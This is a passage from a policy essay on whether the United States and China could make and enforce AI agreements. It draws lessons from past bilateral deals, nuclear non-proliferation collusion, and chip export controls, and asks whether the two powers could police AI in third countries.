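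The Biden administration complained but imposed no penalty for the shortfall. Trump's administration opened a formal investigation only on 24 October 2025, nearly four years after the purchases were due and six days before Trump was to meet Xi in South Korea. With the payoffs used earlier, a penalty delayed by four years deters cheating only if a government's *d* is at least 0.84. Opening the investigation just before the meeting also makes it look like a bargaining tool. Under American law the Trade Representative investigates the alleged breach, decides whether it happened and chooses the response, subject to the president's direction, so Beijing seems to have little reason to accept the verdict.

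### American inspectors and Chinese audits

American law requires a US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade China refused to allow full inspections, saying the auditors' papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted to inventing about $300 million of sales, which showed investors how much the lack of full inspections could matter.

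Congress responded that December with a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Around 200 Chinese companies were at risk of a ban. On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with Chinese regulators that let it choose which audits to inspect, see complete papers and interview staff. The Chinese regulator described the terms more cautiously, saying the Americans would get the papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews.

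In the autumn of 2022, more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. They found serious deficiencies in seven. That December the PCAOB announced that it had full access, which halted the countdown to the trading ban. A year later it fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million. Inspections have continued since then.

This is the most successful of the five cases and the most encouraging for AI. China let foreign inspectors look at papers it had called secret, and the inspectors found faults that Chinese regulators had missed or tolerated. The penalty was also well designed, because Congress had written it into law, so an American negotiator could not give it up in exchange for soybean purchases, and because a breach would have cut Chinese companies off from American investors.

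There are two reasons for caution. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing may have agreed to inspections partly because some of its most sensitive companies were already leaving. The penalty also worked only against China, because Chinese companies wanted American capital while few American companies wanted to list in Shanghai.

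### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Chinese officials used to ban fentanyl-type drugs one at a time, so chemists could stay within the law by slightly changing the molecule. In December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would ban all fentanyl-type drugs, and the ban took effect on 1 May 2019. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States then fell sharply, but Chinese companies adapted by selling the ingredients to Mexican gangs, who made the drug themselves.

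Many of these ingredients have legal uses, so stopping the trade takes constant police work rather than a single ban. Americans can count the drugs they seize at home, but they depend on Beijing to investigate the suppliers. A US House committee reported in 2024 that China had given tax rebates to exporters of fentanyl-type drugs and ingredients. China denies supporting the trade.

Beijing had said that cooperating with Washington on drugs was right in itself, but it suspended that cooperation in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. It resumed cooperating after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In return, Washington removed a Chinese police laboratory from an export blacklist. It had blacklisted the laboratory in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang.

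China has since imposed controls on several more drug ingredients. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two countries' police recently solved multiple cases together and arrested dozens of suspects. American overdose deaths fell by about 27% in 2024, though researchers disagree about how much of the decline Chinese enforcement can explain.

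Trump also tried a penalty, putting a 20% tariff on Chinese goods in early 2025 over fentanyl. In November he halved it as part of a wider trade deal with Beijing. Three months later the US Supreme Court struck down the tariff for reasons unrelated to drugs, ruling that the law he had used did not authorise tariffs.

When China suspended cooperation in 2022, it stopped sharing information and holding meetings but kept its 2019 ban on fentanyl. Reversing a promise that is part of domestic law takes a deliberate act, and Chinese leaders have their own reasons for not wanting fentanyl on sale.

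### Military hotlines

In January 1998 the two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular meetings on safety at sea. Unlike the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, it contained no rules for ships or aircraft. The presidents got a hotline the same year, and the defence ministries got one in 2008.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. For hours after the collision, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

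Chinese officers leave hotline calls unanswered for reasons other than bad equipment. They cannot discuss a crisis with a foreign power until their leaders have agreed on a position, which takes time. Many Chinese strategists also think that a reliable hotline would make American crews bolder about operating near China's coast. If they are right, not answering helps Beijing by keeping those operations risky. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger.

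In 2014 the two governments agreed on additional rules for how ships should behave when they meet, and in 2015 they completed annexes on air encounters and crisis communications. The Pentagon nevertheless counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. It reported far fewer after Biden and Xi met that November, although the rules had not changed. In September 2026, eleven years after the annex on crisis communications, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on the same subject "as soon as possible".

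### Deals held hostage

| Promise | Who could check it? | Penalty for a breach | Did a wider quarrel interrupt it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial hacking (2015) | Intelligence agencies and security companies | Indictments and possible sanctions | Trade talks reportedly delayed sanctions | Intrusions fell, mostly before the pledge; the US later alleged a breach |
| Phase One purchases (2020) | Anyone with trade data | Tariffs, on the complaining side's own judgement | The deal was itself part of a trade war | About 59% of the promised purchases |
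| Audit inspections (2022) | American inspectors | A trading ban fixed by law | No | Inspections took place and found serious faults |
| Fentanyl controls (2019 onwards) | Mostly Chinese police | None at first; tariffs in 2025 | Yes, from 2022 to 2023 | Lasting bans, uneven enforcement |
| Military contacts (1998 onwards) | Both sides, at once | None | Yes, repeatedly | Unanswered calls in 2001 and 2023 |

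After Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended cooperation on drugs and talks on climate change, and cancelled the maritime safety meetings. Three weeks later it signed the audit agreement, and the balloon crisis did not stop the inspections either. This is close to a natural experiment, because Beijing was just as angry with Washington in each case. But suspending the drug talks did it little harm, while refusing the inspectors would have led to a trading ban on Chinese shares.

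An outside check alone does not seem to be enough. Everybody could see the shortfall in purchases and the unanswered calls. A penalty alone doesn't seem to be enough either, because Washington had tariffs and sanctions available and hesitated to use them. The audit deal combined inspection with a penalty that would follow unless Congress changed the law. (It is only one case, and Beijing also had an interest in investors trusting Chinese companies.)

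A government can even gain by suspending cooperation, as the police laboratory case shows. If Beijing learns that it can stop answering AI alerts and get something for resuming, Washington should expect it to stop. Beijing should likewise expect Washington to withhold chips if Washington learns that it can get something for releasing them.

### How reliable is Washington?

The 2015 list of outcomes also contains American promises, including a restated commitment to "encourage and facilitate" exports of commercial high technology to civilian users in China. Seven years later the United States began blocking sales of the best AI chips to all Chinese buyers, including civilian ones. American officials had a serious reason, since the Chinese army could use chips sold to civilian companies. But a Chinese official who reads that promise today will not expect much from an American offer to relax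 chip controls in return for restraint on AI.

In the same list, the two governments promised nearly complete bans on importing and exporting ivory. The United States adopted a near-total ban on trade in African elephant ivory in 2016, and China closed its legal domestic market at the end of 2017. Each government acted at home, without inspectors or penalties, because it already wanted to. Washington had also promised to restrict imports of hunting trophies, but in 2018 it returned to judging them case by case.

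Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris climate agreement together in September 2016. Nine months later, Trump announced that the United States would leave. Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again. Chinese officials also often point to a joint communiqué of August 1982, in which Washington said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Ten years later, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. American officials reply that the intention depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and that China was buying new Russian fighters at the time.

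The trade truces of 2025 and 2026 show how suspicious the two governments are of each other. They agreed to a truce in Geneva on 12 May 2025, and within three weeks each had accused the other of breaking it. Washington complained that China was slow to approve rare-earth exports, while Beijing objected to new American restrictions on chip-design software and warnings against using Huawei's AI chips. In September, soon after another round of talks, Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Beijing replied in October with broad new controls on rare earths. Both governments then suspended these measures for a year, and Washington suspended penalties on Chinese shipping at the same time (USTR 2025).

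The two presidents endorsed a further deal in September 2026 that included, in Xinhua's words, a "30-billion-U.S.-dollar reciprocal tariff reduction". Tighter American rules on AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. About a week later USTR (2026) announced the results of investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, including China. All 14 face proposed additional duties of 15–20%, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The duties are not yet in force and are not aimed at China alone, so they may not break any promise. But if imposed, they would make the September reduction worth much less.

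China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Its rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says the Chinese have learned to deliver on a promise "step by step" so that they keep some leverage if Washington turns hostile.

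Trading small steps in turn is a sensible way to deal with a partner you don't trust, because neither side risks much at any one step. It could work for AI too, if one government shared a few test results, waited for the other to do the same, and then shared more. But a cap on training runs is harder to split into small steps, because a country that only partly complies with a cap is still breaking it.

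Chinese promises tend to fail because Beijing delivers only part of what it agreed to or suddenly suspends the arrangement, while American ones tend to fail because a new president, Congress or a court changes the policy. Neither country's record justifies relying on its word alone. Washington looks most dependable when Congress has passed a law, as with the audits law, which Trump signed and the Biden administration carried out.

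### Is AI easier than trade?

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by the undergraduate Charlie Andrade, argues that AI cooperation can succeed where trade pressure failed. American tariffs and export controls had to change the behaviour of tens of thousands of companies, many of which moved production to Vietnam or Mexico instead. About two dozen laboratories control the most advanced AI, and both governments know who runs them. No company can avoid a shared safety standard by shipping its goods through another country. Both countries would suffer from an AI catastrophe, so neither should want to cheat. Andrade thinks the opportunity will pass as Chinese companies sell their models worldwide and open-weight models spread.

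The small number of companies would help a government that wanted to enforce an accord. The audit deal involved only a handful of important firms, whereas police pursuing fentanyl ingredients face a large and changing set of small traders. But having few companies to control doesn't make a government willing to do it. State-owned companies do much of China's buying of farm goods, energy and aircraft, so Beijing could have ordered many of the Phase One purchases, yet it fell far short. Likewise, the suspects in the worst hacking cases were soldiers or people working with an intelligence service.

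The audits also show that agreeing on a standard does not guarantee that firms will meet it. The Chinese firms knew the American auditing standards and had agreed to follow them, yet seven of the first eight audits that Americans examined had serious faults. An AI company could be just as careless with a safety test if no outsider checked its work.

Andrade expects mutual vulnerability to make a notification channel "self-enforcing" and thinks it needs only one official with enough authority on each side. Shared danger is the best part of this argument, but the history of the military hotlines gives reason to doubt it. Both countries were vulnerable to an accidental war in 2001 and 2023, and the calls still went unanswered. An official who normally has enough authority may lose it in a crisis.

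In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that experts from the two governments meet regularly, without bargaining, to compare their methods for testing models and reducing dangers. Neither side would adopt a safeguard in exchange for the other doing so, and chip controls would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 Geneva talks drifted to politics and trade because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials.

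This plan would give each government less cooperation to withhold as leverage in other disagreements. If Beijing withdrew after a dispute over Taiwan, American companies would keep testing their models, just as China kept its fentanyl ban. But the plan would produce only the safeguards that each government was willing to adopt alone. It also wouldn't prevent either government from suspending talks, as Beijing did with climate talks in 2022. In practice, the AI dialogue has instead been tied to trade. Trade negotiators lead it, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

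### Lessons for the incident channel and for domestic rules

The AI incident channel most resembles the military hotlines, so the two governments should focus more on who answers it than on the line itself. Each could keep technical staff on duty at all hours, with standing permission to confirm an alert and share basic facts before their leaders agree on a position. They could require a reply within an hour, even if it says only that engineers are investigating. Regular use would also help. American and Russian operators have long tested their hotline every hour, so silence would mean that something was wrong. If Washington and Beijing used their channel every week for minor software flaws, refusing a call would at least be a departure from routine.

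Washington and Beijing could also promise not to suspend the channel over Taiwan, tariffs or anything else. Nothing would enforce that promise, so each government should prepare for an AI emergency in which the other does not answer.

The fentanyl case suggests that rules each side enforces at home should be written into domestic law and cover a whole class of dangerous activity, because a ban on one named model, like a ban on one molecule, would soon be outdated. But the law also needs outside inspection, at least of a sample. American inspectors could examine a few Chinese safety tests each year in a place like Hong Kong, and Chinese inspectors could do the same with American tests, with each side choosing which of the other's tests to see.

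The audit deal's fixed penalty would be harder to copy. Congress could bar American cloud companies from hosting models whose Chinese developers refuse inspection. Beijing has no matching threat, because American AI companies do not officially sell to users in China. It would have to use something like restrictions on rare earth exports, which would tie the accord to the trade war again.

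## Could two powers police AI in the rest of the world?

If each side's region is a bloc, the United States and China would have to restrain countries that never agreed to their accord. The United States and the Soviet Union managed something similar when they worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, even while aiming thousands of warheads at each other.

### How Washington and Moscow limited the spread of the bomb

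Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that this bargain could not have worked alone, because some countries wanted the bomb more than anything the treaty offered. The superpowers had to collude, like the members of a cartel, to coerce those countries. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so they could rely on it only if most countries complied willingly.

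Suppose, with invented numbers, that each superpower gains 100 from keeping nuclear weapons scarce and loses 10 for each determined country it coerces. More than 30 countries have explored building these weapons. If the treaty satisfies 25 out of 30, each superpower loses 50 by coercing the other five, which is less than it gains. If the treaty satisfies only 15, the loss rises to 150, and neither superpower would find coercion worthwhile.

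An ally with its own bomb needs its protector less and may drag it into a war. Both superpowers had already had trouble with allies that got the bomb. The Soviet Union helped China start its weapons programme in the 1950s, but the two were bitter rivals by the time China tested a bomb in 1964. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later.

Moscow's main gain from the treaty was a West Germany without nuclear weapons. Washington gave up a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow feared would give the Germans a say in using the bomb. In 1967 the two governments put forward identical drafts of the treaty. Washington benefited because its allies continued to depend on American protection.

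In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters began meeting privately in London. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export conditions in 1978. Each government applies the conditions through its own export licences, and the group has no inspectors or court. The exporters mainly wanted to stop one another from winning orders by setting looser conditions. France had agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants that could extract plutonium for bombs, and West Germany had a similar deal with Brazil.

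Washington dealt with its own allies directly. It threatened to withhold loans for South Korea's reactors and warned that the alliance was at risk, and in 1976 South Korea dropped the French plant. Taiwan promised that year to stop similar work but continued some of it. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington made Taiwan close the reactor.

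The clearest case of cooperation began on 6 August 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the finding. The United States, which had more influence over South Africa than the Soviet Union did, then joined Britain, France and West Germany in pressing the South African government not to test. On 23 August, President Jimmy Carter announced that it had promised not to. The pressure stopped the test, but South Africa went on to build six bombs, which it dismantled for its own reasons around 1990.

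Other countries escaped control. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons. The Soviet Union persuaded North Korea to join in 1985, but North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sometimes a superpower put another goal ahead of stopping the spread of weapons. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, but restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. It cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

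Nine countries have nuclear weapons, still far fewer than 30, and Coe and Vaynman think the treaty and its enforcement deserve much of the credit. Other scholars give more credit to American pressure alone. In a roundtable from H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for diplomatic historians, Coe criticises Nicholas Miller's account of American policy for neglecting the Soviet role. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases don't settle this, because neither government was likely to turn to Moscow for help, so Washington might have succeeded without Soviet cooperation. South Africa is better evidence for collusion, but it is a single case, and collusion only partly succeeded there.

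### Do Washington and Beijing want the same thing?

The Soviet Union and the United States both lost something when an ally got nuclear weapons, whereas Washington and Beijing each want as many countries as possible to use their AI. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes young people in Burkina Faso learning about AI on an American-sponsored course, and trainees from Indonesia and Laos learning about it in eastern China, "along with the Chinese perspective".

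This makes a general ban on spreading AI very unlikely, but Washington and Beijing could still form an AI version of the suppliers' group, whose members competed to sell reactors. The two countries could keep competing for customers while agreeing on conditions of sale, such as requiring every large data centre to keep records of who uses its chips, or barring companies from releasing models that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

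At present, though, US controls in third countries are aimed mostly at China. They are less like the suppliers' group than like CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. The Cold War suggests that such controls need not rule out cooperation with China, since the United States ran CoCom against the Soviet Union while belonging to the suppliers' group with it for nearly two decades.

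### Who belongs to whose region?

Each government leads a group of partner countries. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models, and about two dozen countries had joined by August 2026. China's World AI Cooperation Organization had 38 signatories by then, nine more than at its founding a month earlier, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Neither group has made its members promise to follow its leader's rules on AI safety.

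The groups also overlap. Kazakhstan, a possible source of important minerals, is in both. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the State Department had drafted a letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI, warning that they could not stay in the US-led coalition if they also joined China's. Diarra's *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (2026) notes that the letter was still an unsent draft in mid-August.

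The countries that matter most to AI have strong ties to both sides.

| Place | What it brings to AI | Ties to Washington | Ties to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced chips | Weapons; its largest chip customers | Large trade; Beijing claims the island |
| Netherlands | The only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | NATO; American parts in the machines | Sales of older machines |
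| Gulf states | Energy, money and new data centres | Military protection; American chips | Oil sales |
| South-East Asia | Data centres that serve both sides | American chips and cloud companies | Its largest trading partner |
| India | Engineers and a huge market | Pax Silica; American technology companies | Trade and BRICS, but also a border dispute |
| Europe | A rich market with its own AI law | NATO; American cloud services | Trade; rare earths |

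Taiwan is the hardest to assign to either region. Washington would insist on treating TSMC as part of the US supply chain, but Beijing could not sign a text that put Taiwan in an American region. The two governments would probably have to leave Taiwan out of the text and write rules about chips instead.

The Netherlands has already come under pressure from both powers. In September 2025 its government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, citing bad management. American officials had earlier told the Dutch that the company would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid US restrictions. After the takeover, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia's chips are less advanced than AI chips, but a Dutch minister asked to enforce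 an American rule on ASML will remember China's response.

Gulf governments have mostly sided with Washington on chips, in return for American investment and access to advanced chips. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

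India and Europe are too large for either power to police. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered unfair, and in 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from rules that India's 1974 nuclear test had prompted. The European Union polices American companies in its own market by regulating the models they sell there.

### What Washington can withhold

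Chip licences are the strongest tool. Since 2023, American exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in Malaysia. The Commerce Department reminded exporters of this in May 2026, Quartz reported. But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent the Chinese company access to them over the internet.

The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of *total processing performance*, an American measure that combines a chip's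 speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

A Chinese company might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of ten data centres. But the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, as ten centres training one model would have to. Splitting the rental would therefore help mainly with small experiments and with running finished models. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

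The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt, so Microsoft can get chips for its data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. This may be sensible security policy, but the Malaysian government will not see it as neutral policing.

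BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The Treasury is Bessent's department, so the officials who lead the AI talks with Beijing helped write the rule that cuts off China's access to rented chips. That could help in a negotiation, since they know exactly what they could offer to relax. It could also lead Beijing to treat any proposal about third countries as another way to contain China.

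China was on course to get the equivalent of a million H100s from foreign clouds in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), Ahmed reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as Washington tightens chip controls and American companies stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models.

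Washington can also withhold access to American models. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable cut off users in every country for more than two weeks. But the November rule deleted the Biden administration's export-control category for model parameters, so Washington would have to rely on individual orders like the June one, and the legal basis for such orders is doubtful.

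Some financial tools for enforcement are much stronger than others. The United States promised $50 million in aid at a Pax Silica summit in June, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. That would buy fewer than 1,700 H100s at $30,000 each. An American administration could apply far more pressure by threatening to cut a company off from banks that deal in dollars if it refused to follow the rules at its data centre.

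### The pact of November 2026

In the week of the Shenzhen summit, American officials signed the San Francisco Declaration with counterparts from Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The signatories promised to do more to protect AI technology that would give a hostile state a large military or intelligence advantage if stolen or illegally acquired. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign a week later, according to 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*.

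Helberg called the partners' decision to treat this security as a shared responsibility historic. The declaration's practical content is modest so far. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Singapore signed it in the same week that Washington put it on the list of places that might leak chips, so signing apparently did not earn Singapore much trust.

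Beijing objected at once. On 16 November, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

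Beijing's complaint is partly fair, since the declaration protects technology from China rather than protecting the world from dangerous AI. But the working groups could be useful under an accord. Officials who have learned to trace chips through Singapore and Dubai to keep them from the Chinese army could use the same records to find a laboratory breaking a safety rule.

### An uneven pair of policemen

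Beijing has much less computing power to give or withhold. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated from satellite data that it had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028 (Cottier and Bye 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Two months earlier Epoch AI had estimated that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia (Somala and Bye 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

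Comparing one site with another is a poor guide to national totals, because China could have many medium-sized data centres. The estimate for Huawei and Nvidia is more useful, since it covers what each country could supply to others. A government that wants a large data centre in the next few years will need American chips, so Beijing cannot pressure it by threatening to withhold chips.

Beijing's influence comes instead from its ability to offer or withhold loans, rare earths and access to the Chinese market. It also decides whether Chinese companies may publish their next open-weight models. Many developers in poorer countries depend on such models because they are free. Dividing the policing by subject would therefore match each power's influence better than dividing it by region. Washington would do most of the policing of chips worldwide, and Beijing would have to do most of the policing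 of strong open models. Each would then depend on the other for something it could not do alone, as Washington depended on Moscow's satellites in 1977.

### What crosses every border

A bloc's border works only if officials can stop things from crossing it. Chips are the easiest thing to stop, and people still smuggle them. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to finish the example's training run in a year and a half. Third countries have begun to act too. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and Malaysia now requires a permit to send American AI chips abroad.

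Customs officers can't see the use of rented chips, because the chips don't move. A user in Shenzhen can send code to a data centre in Johor and receive a trained model an hour after the run ends. The data centre's owner can see who pays, but if the payer is a shell company, the owner may not know who is behind it. The United States already asks some buyers to check who their users are. Under a rule that took effect in January 2026, a company exporting chips such as the H200 to China must, among other conditions, have safeguards against unsuitable remote users, according to Baker McKenzie.

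Models spread more easily. In a November 2026 essay, Parekh lists smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models as the three sources that kept Chinese companies close to the frontier. A developer needs only an account to copy a model through its outputs, or a download to copy an open-weight model, so it hardly matters whose region the developer is in.

This matters most for the risk from terrorists and criminals, who need only one dangerous model. Suppose 20 developers could build a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, and each has a 5% chance in any year of releasing it without working safeguards. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 64%. If an accord covers 18 of the developers and cuts their chance to 0.5% each, the total falls to about 18% a year, which is still 62% over five years. More than half of the remaining yearly risk comes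 from the two developers outside the accord. Such an accord might do a great deal to calm a race between the superpowers, but it leaves a serious risk of misuse.

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by four American and Chinese scholars, Kyle Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which people who want to do harm look for the model with the weakest safeguards. He thinks common American and Chinese guidelines would prevent it, and suggests that the two governments also share information about people who have tried to misuse AI. Zheng Lefeng replies that US–China cooperation is necessary but not sufficient, because governments cannot guard AI the way they guard plutonium.

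Zheng is right that two governments cannot close every gap, and the arithmetic suggests that outsiders leave a large one. But the most dangerous models at any moment come from a few developers, nearly all American or Chinese. Safeguards on those models would at least give other countries some time.

### Countries that never agreed

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot create obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so the United States and China could not legally order Malaysia to admit inspectors. They could make inspections a condition of buying their chips, but a country with no other supplier may feel it has little choice.

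Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports mass protests in the Philippines against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The protesters object to a building project rather than to safety rules, but a government facing such protests will find it harder to let American officials check its data centres. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that resistance hurts the enforcers as well as the country that resists, because two powers have the resources to coerce only a few holdouts.

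Dividing the world into regions would also give both powers a reason to fight over countries at the edges. If each polices the data centres in its own region, persuading Kazakhstan to change sides would take that country's computing power out of the rival's control. The two powers already clash over much smaller things. In September the American embassy in Panama presented a pilot system for checking the origin of cargo for AI data centres, and Guo responded with a warning about exclusive groupings, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). Dividing territory can also lead to war, as it did in Korea during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow split the country at the 38th parallel in 1945 as a temporary measure, and within five years war broke out across the line.

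Neither government will say openly that it wants a sphere of influence. When a reporter asked about the American letter in August, Chinese spokesman Lin Jian said, "All countries have the right to choose their cooperation partners" (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). Mao had said in June that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). American governments have long condemned spheres of influence too, though Trump's administrations are harder to believe. His National Security Strategy of December 2025 rejects global domination by anyone, but also claims a leading role for the United States throughout the Western Hemisphere.

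An agreement between blocs would need a list of the countries in each, and neither government could publish one. Without a list, nobody would be responsible for a breach in Kazakhstan, for example.

### Two suppliers instead of two spheres

The main reply to these objections is that the United States and China dominate advanced AI. Chan points out that their laboratories develop and run the vast majority of the top models, and that the most powerful computing clusters are in the two countries. If both enforced the same rules at home, they would cover most of the danger without giving orders to other countries. On this view, Kazakhstan's consent is desirable, but the accord could start without it.

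The reply holds for now but gets weaker each year. With 35,000 GB300s, each at least twice as fast as an H100, G42 or Humain could already complete the example training run in about six weeks. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model, dozens of countries might soon have enough. The number of places able to train a dangerous model could rise steadily even if the two powers kept the same share of the world's chips.

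Most of those countries would still be using chips from one of two suppliers, so even without a list, each government could take responsibility for the chips and models it exports, wherever they end up. In Kazakhstan, for example, Washington would be responsible for Nvidia chips and Beijing for Huawei chips, whichever group the country belonged to. If Beijing saw signs of a forbidden training run on American chips in the Gulf, it could tell Washington and ask it to act, much as Moscow did over the Kalahari. This would not work for models that anyone can copy, and it would fail if a third country learned to make its own advanced chips.

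Policing by two powers would also need something like the bargain in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to Chan's collection, argues that US–China cooperation should help developing countries manage AI risks rather than exclude them from the technology. Many of these countries face cybercrime and disinformation but have few skilled officials to deal with them. Washington and Beijing could offer reliable access to chips and models, and help with testing, to any country that kept records of who used its data centres and let someone check them. If both suppliers set the same conditions, no government could get better terms by playing one against the other. Because they would lose that leverage, third countries would want a lot in return for accepting the conditions, as the countries without nuclear weapons did in 1968.

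## What would make an AI order "rules-based"?

A *rules-based order* is, roughly, an international order in which stated, general rules bind strong and weak states alike. Governments that use the phrase disagree about which rules it covers and who gets to write them. If the United States and China agreed on conditions for selling chips and models, Malaysia or Kazakhstan would want to know whether those conditions were rules in this sense or just the terms of the two largest suppliers.

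### A disputed phrase

For about two decades, American, European and Japanese officials have used "rules-based international order" to mean a mix of the UN Charter, treaties, trade rules and informal habits of cooperation. In June 2022 Biden wrote in the New York Times that Russia's war in Ukraine could end the rules-based international order, but he did not mention international law.

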